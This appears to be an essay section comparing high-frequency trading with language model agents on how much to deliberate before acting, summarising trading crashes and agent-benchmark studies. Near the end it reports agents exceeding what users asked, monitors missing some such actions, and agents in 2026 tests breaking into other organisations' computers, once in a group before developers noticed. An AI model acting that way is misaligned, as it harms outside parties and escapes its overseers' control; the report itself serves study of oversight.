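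Firms soon beat the cable with chains of microwave towers. Even a perfectly straight cable would need 11.4 milliseconds for the round trip, because light travels more slowly in fibre than in air. Microwaves travel through air at nearly the speed of light, so they need about 8. Within a few years the best links took roughly 8.5 milliseconds, which left almost no room for improvement.

Better software could not have saved those milliseconds, so the owners of some of the fastest programs in the world paid people to dig trenches and put up towers. We'd expect this if speeding up the slow physical step becomes the valuable thing to do. Aquilina and colleagues also mention firms renting space on the roofs of exchanges, and a plan for dedicated satellite links between continents.

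The investment in speed didn't eliminate the profits firms were competing for. Budish and colleagues studied mismatches between the price of a futures contract and the price of a fund that follows the same index. The median mismatch lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Faster firms took the money from slightly slower firms and had to keep spending to stay ahead.

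### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its offer before the auction. If it didn't, A and B would have to bid against each other for the 400 shares, which would push the price towards £10.005.

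If a market held ten auctions a second, a firm that is 5 microseconds faster would gain from its speed only when news arrived in the last 5 microseconds before an auction. That would be the case for one piece of news in 20,000. People wouldn't notice a wait of a tenth of a second.

Taiwan's stock exchange held batch auctions every few seconds for years, but it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Most large exchanges have never tried anything other than continuous trading. They sell fast connections and data to firms that compete on speed, so they'd lose income if speed stopped mattering. Defenders of high-frequency trading also say it has made trading cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading reduced costs, but they think batch auctions would keep that benefit.

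### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The markets were already nervous about Greece's debts when Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, began using a program to sell a large number of E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program had to sell 75,000 contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, notes that a sale of this size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

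The official report, by staff of two American regulators, gives the following timeline:

| Time (afternoon) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, and high-frequency firms are among the buyers |
| 2:41 | Those firms start selling the contracts they have built up |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
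| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading restarts, and the price soon steadies and then rises |
| By about 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss at $1 trillion. Some shares traded for a penny because the only offers left in the order book were ones nobody had expected to be used.

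The selling program received feedback quickly, but its rule was dangerous because it responded to trading volume, which is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, the program sells 18,000, although no new buyer has arrived.

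In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash, but contributed to it by taking the available offers ahead of slower traders. The fast traders' pattern of buying and selling didn't change when prices fell.

Other firms used more cautious programs, many of which stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far so that people could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers.

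The cause of the crash is still in dispute. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London who had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed.

### Knight Capital

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital nearly destroyed itself in 45 minutes. Its engineers had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server switched on code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough, but in 2005 engineers had moved the part that kept count, so the code no longer stopped.

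On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. While processing 212 customer orders, the server made about four million trades in 154 shares, about 1,500 trades a second. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those too. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and another trading firm acquired it the next year.

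A second person could have prevented this by spending a few minutes checking the eighth server. Once trading started, losses grew at machine speed while Knight's staff looked for the fault, and their first attempted repair made things worse.

### Crashes that last less than a second

Most sudden price movements are much smaller than these two. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for what they called ultrafast extreme events. In each event, a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. Their 2013 paper reports 18,520 of these events, around 14 per trading day across the whole market.

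Johnson and colleagues found that the shortest events followed a different statistical pattern from the longer ones. They took this as evidence that markets behave differently below about one second, where people cannot intervene and programs react only to other programs. They also reported that events in bank shares became more common before the 2008 financial crisis, though much else about bank shares was also changing then.

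A price can fall that quickly without any interaction between programs. If buyers of a $10 share want only 500 shares at each one-cent step, one person's order to sell 5,500 will push the price down ten cents almost at once. That is a 1 per cent fall, enough to count as a crash. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon studied such events in 2012 and mainly blamed a type of order that uses up the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere.

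Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues later studied extreme price movements over ten-second periods and found that high-frequency traders usually traded against the movement, which tended to soften it. The traders did this less reliably when several shares moved sharply at once. The count by Johnson and colleagues is therefore good evidence that prices often jump faster than people can react, but weaker evidence that groups of fast programs cause the jumps.

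### Slowing trading down and stopping it

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds deliberately. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. During that time IEX can update certain orders whose prices follow the rest of the market, so a fast firm can't trade against them at the old price.

Canada's TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015, but let many of the market makers' orders skip it. When a large investor bought on several exchanges at once, market makers could see the trades elsewhere and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the investor's order arrived. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues concluded in 2017 that this raised trading costs across the Canadian market. A Bank of Canada working paper the next year found no evidence of a market-wide effect. The details of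 a delay, particularly who is exempt, probably matter more than its length.

Circuit breakers stop trading after a large price movement. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. An industry working group judged that the pauses had worked as intended, though nobody can know how prices would have moved without them.

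Pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, separate rules for individual shares and funds triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in one day, making it harder to value some funds. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the fourth day, the market fell 5 per cent, reopened after the pause and reached 7 per cent within minutes, so trading ended less than half an hour after it began. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

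The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for programs to send new offers but not for most people to understand what had happened. A 15-minute pause gives people time to think, and at s = 1,000 it would give a fast mind more than ten days. But the pause helps only if the problem is a lack of time to think. Investors who are selling because of bad news may think about it for 15 minutes and then sell.

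Regulators are now considering how more capable AI will affect the market. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund suggested that exchanges and authorities might need new circuit breakers for AI-driven trading. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that models built in similar ways could all sell at once, and that a model might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. Both institutions were describing possible risks rather than events that had happened. The IMF also found that AI-run exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, which is much more often than other actively managed share funds but extremely slow compared with high-frequency traders racing in London.

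### Acting often with little thought

High-frequency trading programs send huge numbers of orders and do very little computing before each, which doesn't fit the prediction that fast minds act rarely and carefully. In half of the London races, the winner beat the loser by less than 46 microseconds. The older Nvidia chip described earlier needs about twice that long for a single large matrix multiplication. Even a mind at s = 1,000 would experience 46 microseconds as about a twentieth of a second, which is too short to deliberate.

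People do the careful thinking beforehand, when they study past prices and write the rules. The resulting trading program is a contingency plan for thousands of situations, and during a race it only looks up the answer. This makes sense because a delay of a few microseconds can lose the whole prize, while a mistake usually costs a few pounds and another race begins within a minute.

Any one of Knight's four million trades would have been cheap to reverse, but the firm couldn't survive all of them together. Judging each act separately can miss this kind of danger. For a mind that acts very often, the decisions that deserve long deliberation may be whether to switch on the policy that produces the acts and what will make it stop.

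Markets do support the narrower claim that speed is used where results return quickly. Firms gain a great deal from reacting in microseconds when the exchange replies in microseconds, and would gain nothing from buying houses that way. But people chose the market, the rules and the aim. A program built to trade on stale quotes can't turn down a £2 prize to do something else, so its behaviour isn't evidence of what a more general mind would prefer.

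These markets also combine quick feedback with competition, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to how little time programs spend thinking. Frequent batch auctions could help separate the two effects. Results would still arrive within a tenth of a second, but being first would rarely decide who wins. If firms then used most of that time to compute a better price, it would suggest that competition, more than fast feedback, had kept their programs from thinking longer.

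## Whether current language model agents behave as if thought were cheap

High-frequency trading programs act with almost no thought. Language model agents are closer to the minds the predictions describe, because they write out reasoning before they act and can do many kinds of work. Whether they should think a lot before acting depends on how long thinking takes and how much it costs compared with acting, and the comparison comes out differently for time than for money.

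### How fast and how cheap their thinking is

Most leading models still write at about the speed Erdil calculated for older chips. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* puts these two models at 54 and 52 tokens a second. Models run much faster on special hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces that selected customers can use GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed. According to VentureBeat, Cerebras runs the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 at close to 1,000. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports Amazon's claim that its programming model, Ergo, reaches up to 2,200.

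The last column compares these speeds with a quick typist, using the earlier estimate that 50 tokens a second makes s about 20 for writing:

| Model | Tokens a second | Approximate s for writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 52 to 54 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 300 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | nearly 1,000 | 400 |
| Ergo on Amazon's new chips | up to 2,200 | 900 |

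The higher figures are mostly sellers' claims, and they cover only writing speed. VentureBeat reports a test by Artificial Analysis in which Kimi took 5.6 seconds to complete a 500-token response on Cerebras chips. Writing 500 tokens at full speed would take only half a second, so most of the remaining time probably went to reasoning before the answer.

For quick reactions, s can be below one. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay, estimates that chat models react once or twice a second, while people in conversation react five to ten times a second.

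Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI on his own website, argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that models could become much faster because current speeds are far from the physical limits. In one demonstration, a model took 1,500 milliseconds to write a program, and he wouldn't be surprised if engineers could cut this to about 10 milliseconds. They could design a programming language that needs fewer tokens, train the model to reason with much less text, shrink it, and build a chip with the model fixed in its circuits. The 150-fold speed-up is a guess, and part of it would come from generating fewer tokens rather than generating each one faster. He also assumes plenty of money and electricity, so this faster thought might not be cheap.

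A language model's thought is now cheap compared with human work. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the most expensive new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At that price, as much text as a quick typist writes in an hour costs about 36 cents. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode, which writes up to 2.5 times as fast, whereas Hanson expected an hour of an emulation's thought to cost the same at any speed.

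### Where the time and money go

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for their daily work. The agent handles each request in a series of steps. In each step, the model writes text and usually calls a tool, such as a command or a file search, then reads the result. An average request took about nine steps and 4.3 minutes. The model's writing took 41 per cent of this time, and tools took most of the rest.

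The agents spent 92 per cent of total session time waiting for people between requests, partly because developers left some sessions open for days. With each wait capped at one hour, the share is still 64 per cent.

How agents divide their time between writing and using tools varies widely. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open models on five standard sets of tasks and found that the model's work took 71 to 98 per cent of the time. In *SPORK* (2026), tools took 16 to 37 per cent on three sets of tasks. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), tools took 39 per cent for programming and 62 per cent for questions that required searching stored documents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts the time needed to set up each agent and its workspace. Setup took 31 to 48 per cent of the total, and the model took 40 to 45 per cent.

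These shares limit how much an agent gains from faster writing. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that, in the chip company's own test, the fast service completed a set of office tasks 5.6 times as quickly as the standard one. If writing sped up 14 times, Amdahl's law implies that writing took about 88 per cent of the time on the standard service, and that everything else takes about 65 per cent of the time on the fast one. For the average request in TraceLab, the same speed-up in writing would make the agent only 1.6 times as fast.

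Most of a coding agent's actions take less time than the thought before them. In TraceLab, the median stretch of writing lasted 5.7 seconds and the median tool call 0.3 seconds. To save time, an agent should therefore often try things, as people do with the eight-puzzle when a move takes one keystroke. But 4 per cent of the tool calls lasted more than a minute, and they accounted for 85 per cent of all tool time. A few more seconds of thought before one of those calls would be worthwhile if it had even a modest chance of making the call unnecessary.

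An average step cost 11 cents at list prices, of which only about one cent was for the text the model wrote. Most of the rest paid for rereading the session's history, which the model does at every step. For 11 cents, Claude Opus could write about 4,400 more tokens, over eight times as many as it wrote in an average step. Thinking longer to save a step would often save money, even counting the cost of rereading the extra text, but it would usually take more time.

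An agent normally computes nothing while it waits. *SPORK* describes the standard loop, in which the model stalls until the tool returns a result. Systems that guess the next tool call, such as the one Ji and colleagues trained, are additions to that loop. Stalling costs little at first, but a long pause can be expensive. Providers store the processed history of a session so that the next step can read it at about a tenth of the normal price, but they delete it if the session stays idle for too long. A typical Claude step in TraceLab reread 126,000 tokens. At Opus prices, this costs about 6 cents from storage and 79 cents if the provider has to process the history again. Most of these deletions happened while an agent was waiting for a person.

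### Thinking instead of acting

If thought can replace action, an agent that thinks more should need fewer steps. Yuan and colleagues tested this by running the same models with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Google's Gemma took an average of 18 turns with reasoning and 109 without. Reasoning mostly replaced actions that were achieving nothing, and much of the difference came from failed file edits. Without reasoning, Gemma tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95 per cent of the attempts failed, because it kept retrying instead of working out what was wrong. Reasoning also tended to save turns for Alibaba's Qwen, but far fewer.

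More thought also helps agents succeed, up to a point. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. They let the model reason freely, stopped it after a fixed number of tokens, or used StreamStop, their own method for deciding when it had thought enough:

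| Reasoning before each action | Reasoning tokens per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.2% |
| Low fixed limit | 1,257 | 32.8% |
| Higher fixed limit | 3,348 | 39.0% |
| StreamStop | 3,464 | 42.8% |
| As long as the model wants | 5,945 | 43.0% |

The first 1,257 reasoning tokens raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. When StreamStop chose where to stop, leaving out the last 2,500 or so made no clear difference to that rate. The model had been reasoning as if those tokens took no time, but at 50 tokens a second they add about 50 seconds to a task.

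StreamStop uses a smaller model to read the reasoning as it appears. Oh and Lee had recorded which action the main model would take if they interrupted it at different points, and they trained the system to predict when further reasoning would no longer change that action. Let ρ₁ be the chance that stopping now gives the same action as full reasoning, and ρ₂ the chance after n more checkpoints. The system should continue only if

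ρ₂/ρ₁ ≥ (1/γ)ⁿ,

where γ is slightly below one and sets the price of thinking. With γ = 0.99, ten more checkpoints are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a match by at least 10.6 per cent. This is a practical version of the value of computation, except that it treats the model's final choice as correct. If a model talks itself out of a good answer, the rule counts that as progress.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Should Agents Think?* that language model agents typically reason before every action, even when an earlier plan already settles what to do. They took successful runs, removed one piece of reasoning at a time, and checked whether the model still gave the original actions about the same probability. If it did, they left that piece out. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the shortened runs and with reinforcement learning. Compared with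 ordinary training, this cut reasoning tokens by 32 to 80 per cent on four sets of tasks, with similar success rates.

The effect of skipping a thought depends on when the agent skips it. In *Agent-Omit*, Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed a small model's reasoning at a single turn in WebShop and let it finish the task. Success rates fell when they removed the reasoning at the first turn, where the agent makes its plan, or near the end. Removing it at some of the middle turns raised success and saved tokens. Agents apparently need training to learn not to plan again at every turn.

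Some leading models may already have learned to complete tasks with little reasoning. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, GPT-5.5 completed 91 per cent of the tasks using about 1,000 reasoning tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 completed 78 per cent using about 17,000. This shows that long reasoning doesn't guarantee success, but not that brevity helped, because the two models differ in many other ways.

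Agents can also think when they ought to act. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues examined 4,018 recordings of agents repairing software. They used a language model to score how much each agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from the program. Agents scored high if they planned at length without acting, sent several commands that depended on one another without waiting for the first result, or gave up because they predicted a failure. These agents solved fewer problems. Harder problems may cause both long reasoning and failure, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures.

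Cuadron and colleagues also tried to reduce overthinking by running OpenAI's o1 model twice at a low reasoning setting and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This solved nearly 30 per cent more problems than a single attempt at that setting. It cost 43 per cent less than one attempt at the high setting, which solved only slightly more. It makes little sense for an agent to predict a test's result at length when it can run the test in seconds.

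*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), by Junhong Shen and colleagues, supports the same view for web browsing. When the agent thought it had finished, they told it to check again, which gave it more steps on the website. That improved results more than spending the same number of tokens on longer reasoning before each step. They then trained an agent while gradually raising the limit on its steps, and it learned to explore more and to turn back from dead ends.

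So unless someone trains them to, these agents don't adjust their reasoning much to the time and resources that thinking takes compared with acting. The simulated shops and apps in these experiments also respond almost immediately, so the experiments don't test slow feedback. A researcher could test the prediction by giving an agent two versions of the same task, one where it is told that each action takes a day and one where each action takes a second, and checking whether it reasons longer and acts less in the slow version.

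### Choosing tests for what they reveal

An agent that thinks well before acting should run the tests most likely to change its decision. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied this in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, using tasks where every check reduces the final reward. In the simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess at any time or check a box, and each check multiplies the eventual reward by a factor γ < 1.

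With two boxes, one check reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth γ. If γ is 0.9, the agent should guess only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. Ding and colleagues give the same threshold for any number of boxes, but with three or more it can lead to too much checking. Suppose the chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent and γ is 0.6. The threshold favours checking, but guessing at once is worth 0.5 and checking the likeliest box first is worth only 0.48. The mistake is small here, and the experiment still shows that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, can weigh the benefit of a check against the lost reward when given the chances.

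Agents did worse in more realistic tasks, where they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. In one, a model could answer a factual question from memory or search for information first. If a search would make the answer right 80 per cent of the time and reduce the reward by a tenth, searching is worth 0.72 of the full reward on average, so the model should search unless it is more than 72 per cent sure of its answer. But models are poor at judging how sure they should be. On one set of questions, a model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. A simple statistical correction reduced the difference to 3 points.

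In another task, agents had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format, though the file's name gave hints. They could test one feature of the format, such as which character separates the columns, or run the code and see whether it worked. Agents given only instructions chose badly between testing and running, and so did agents trained on the task with ordinary reinforcement learning.

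Ding and colleagues then added a separate step that estimates the relevant probabilities and gives them to the agent. With these estimates, the agents adjusted their checking to the situation without further training, and reinforcement learning improved them more. So the models could already reason about whether a check was worth making, but they needed other software to supply the probabilities.

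Without such help, agents often follow a routine. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT's Deep Research always asked one round of clarifying questions before it searched, and that SWE-agent, a programming agent, always read the existing code first. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern across several kinds of work. In some sets of tasks, reading and searching made up 60 to 80 per cent of an agent's tool calls in the first quarter of a run and almost none in the last quarter. Looking before acting is reasonable, but an agent that values information would look longer in an unfamiliar project than in a familiar one.

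*BoxingGym* (2025), by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, measures experiment choice more directly. It contains ten simulated environments built from scientific models, in areas such as psychology and ecology. An agent proposes experiments, sees the results and then has to predict new ones or explain its findings. Because the researchers know the model behind each environment, they can calculate the expected information gain of each experiment. GPT-4o struggled both to choose informative experiments and to draw the right conclusions from them. Letting an agent build explicit statistical models didn't reliably help.

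Language models also tend to settle too early on whatever has worked so far. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models bandit problems like the choice between two treatments, but with more options. Even the larger models left many options untried. In one experiment, the researchers asked a model to work through a standard method for balancing exploration and reward. Its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it followed its reasoning only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the option with the best results so far instead. Reinforcement learning made the models explore more.

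This last result fits poorly with the prediction that agents that can think at length between tests will choose their tests well. More reasoning wouldn't have helped Gemma much, because it had already found the right answer but didn't act on it. But Gemma 2 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer models may be better at acting on their conclusions. GPT-5 did well in Ginkgo's laboratory, though with human help.

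### Working in parallel

By default, agents mostly act one step at a time. In TraceLab, the average step contained 1.2 tool calls, and at least nine steps in ten contained no more than two. Making one call at a time is sensible when a call takes a third of a second and its result affects the next one. But the agent rereads the history at every step, so one that needs to look at five files could save money by opening them all at once. Zhu and colleagues recommend encouraging agents to make more calls per step.

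People can make agents work in parallel by building a system around them. Amazon says teams of agents ran hundreds of experiments at the same time while designing parts of a chip, with automatic checks on each design. According to Computertrends, the agents did in about a week what had taken engineers months, and produced a circuit that was almost 30 per cent more energy-efficient. These are Amazon's claims about its own product. Anthropic put the number of agents on a single internal platform at about 30,000 in September 2026. That figure shows how far companies have taken this approach, but it doesn't measure how much useful work each additional agent does.

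How much a team of agents gains over a single agent depends on whether the task can be divided. Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On a financial analysis task that divides into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Extra agents can't shorten the critical path of such a task. The teams also had the same total budget as the single agent, so the messages they sent each other left less of it for the problem.

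Agents that work in parallel also tend to repeat one another's work. Anthropic reported this problem in 2025 in its account of building a research system in which one agent plans a search and hands parts of it to others. On an internal test, the system did 90 per cent better than a single agent. But early versions sent out as many as 50 helpers for a simple question, and helpers with vague instructions ran the same searches. The engineers had to tell the planning agent how many helpers to use for each kind of question and how to divide the work. Even then, the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

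In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. They made good progress while there were many separate tests to pass. When all that remained was to compile Linux, a single huge program, all 16 found the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. They had plenty of time to think, but their shared habits led them to the same fault first. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with an existing compiler and giving each copy different files to compile with the new one, so that they found different faults.

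Faster models may lead people to use smaller batches. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning. With the Ultrafast service, OpenAI says, they can run several rounds during the working day. That fits the glue example, but it will work only when the model's speed causes the delay.

### Care before irreversible steps

Extra reasoning before an action that might destroy something valuable costs little compared with the possible loss. At 50 tokens a second and $40 per million tokens, another minute of reasoning costs 12 cents. Spending far more than that is justified when an agent is about to delete a company's database.

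Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions from records, so it may have misjudged some. Even a small share can be a large number when agents take many millions of actions.

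In the same study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and on the most complex ones it stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can recognize to some extent when it is unsure. However, the most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11 per cent were to get approval before an action. The surrounding software already asks for permission before many risky commands, so we can't tell from the low figure how careful the model would be without those requests.

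Other experiments suggest that agents often fail to ask when they should. In a 2025 study, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed important details from descriptions of software faults. Most models went ahead without asking unless the instructions encouraged questions. They also had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, and an agent can't be careful about a gap it doesn't notice, however much thinking it can do. When the models did ask, their results improved by as much as 74 per cent.

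Asking the user a question takes much more of an agent's wall-clock time than thinking does. In TraceLab, people took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. Developers who want agents to work unattended therefore have a reason to make them ask less, and a user who returns after an hour to find the agent still waiting for an answer would probably prefer that too.

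An agent's permission requests are a weak safeguard if people stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Experienced users let the agent proceed without asking more often than new users did, though they also interrupted it more. As an alternative to permission requests, Anthropic introduced a second model that checks each risky action and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the second model missed 17 per cent. It probably does better than a person who approves nearly everything, but that would be a high miss rate for actions that nobody can undo.

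In 2026, agents at more than one AI company also broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In one case, hundreds of agents did so as a group before their developers noticed.

Most of this evidence is about whether agents ask or stop, and little of it is about how long they think first. A researcher could measure that by giving an agent the same command to run in two folders, one with a backup and one without. An agent that deliberates more before irreversible acts would write more reasoning or run more checks in the folder without a backup. If it did so only when its instructions mentioned the backup, the extra care would be due to whoever wrote the instructions.
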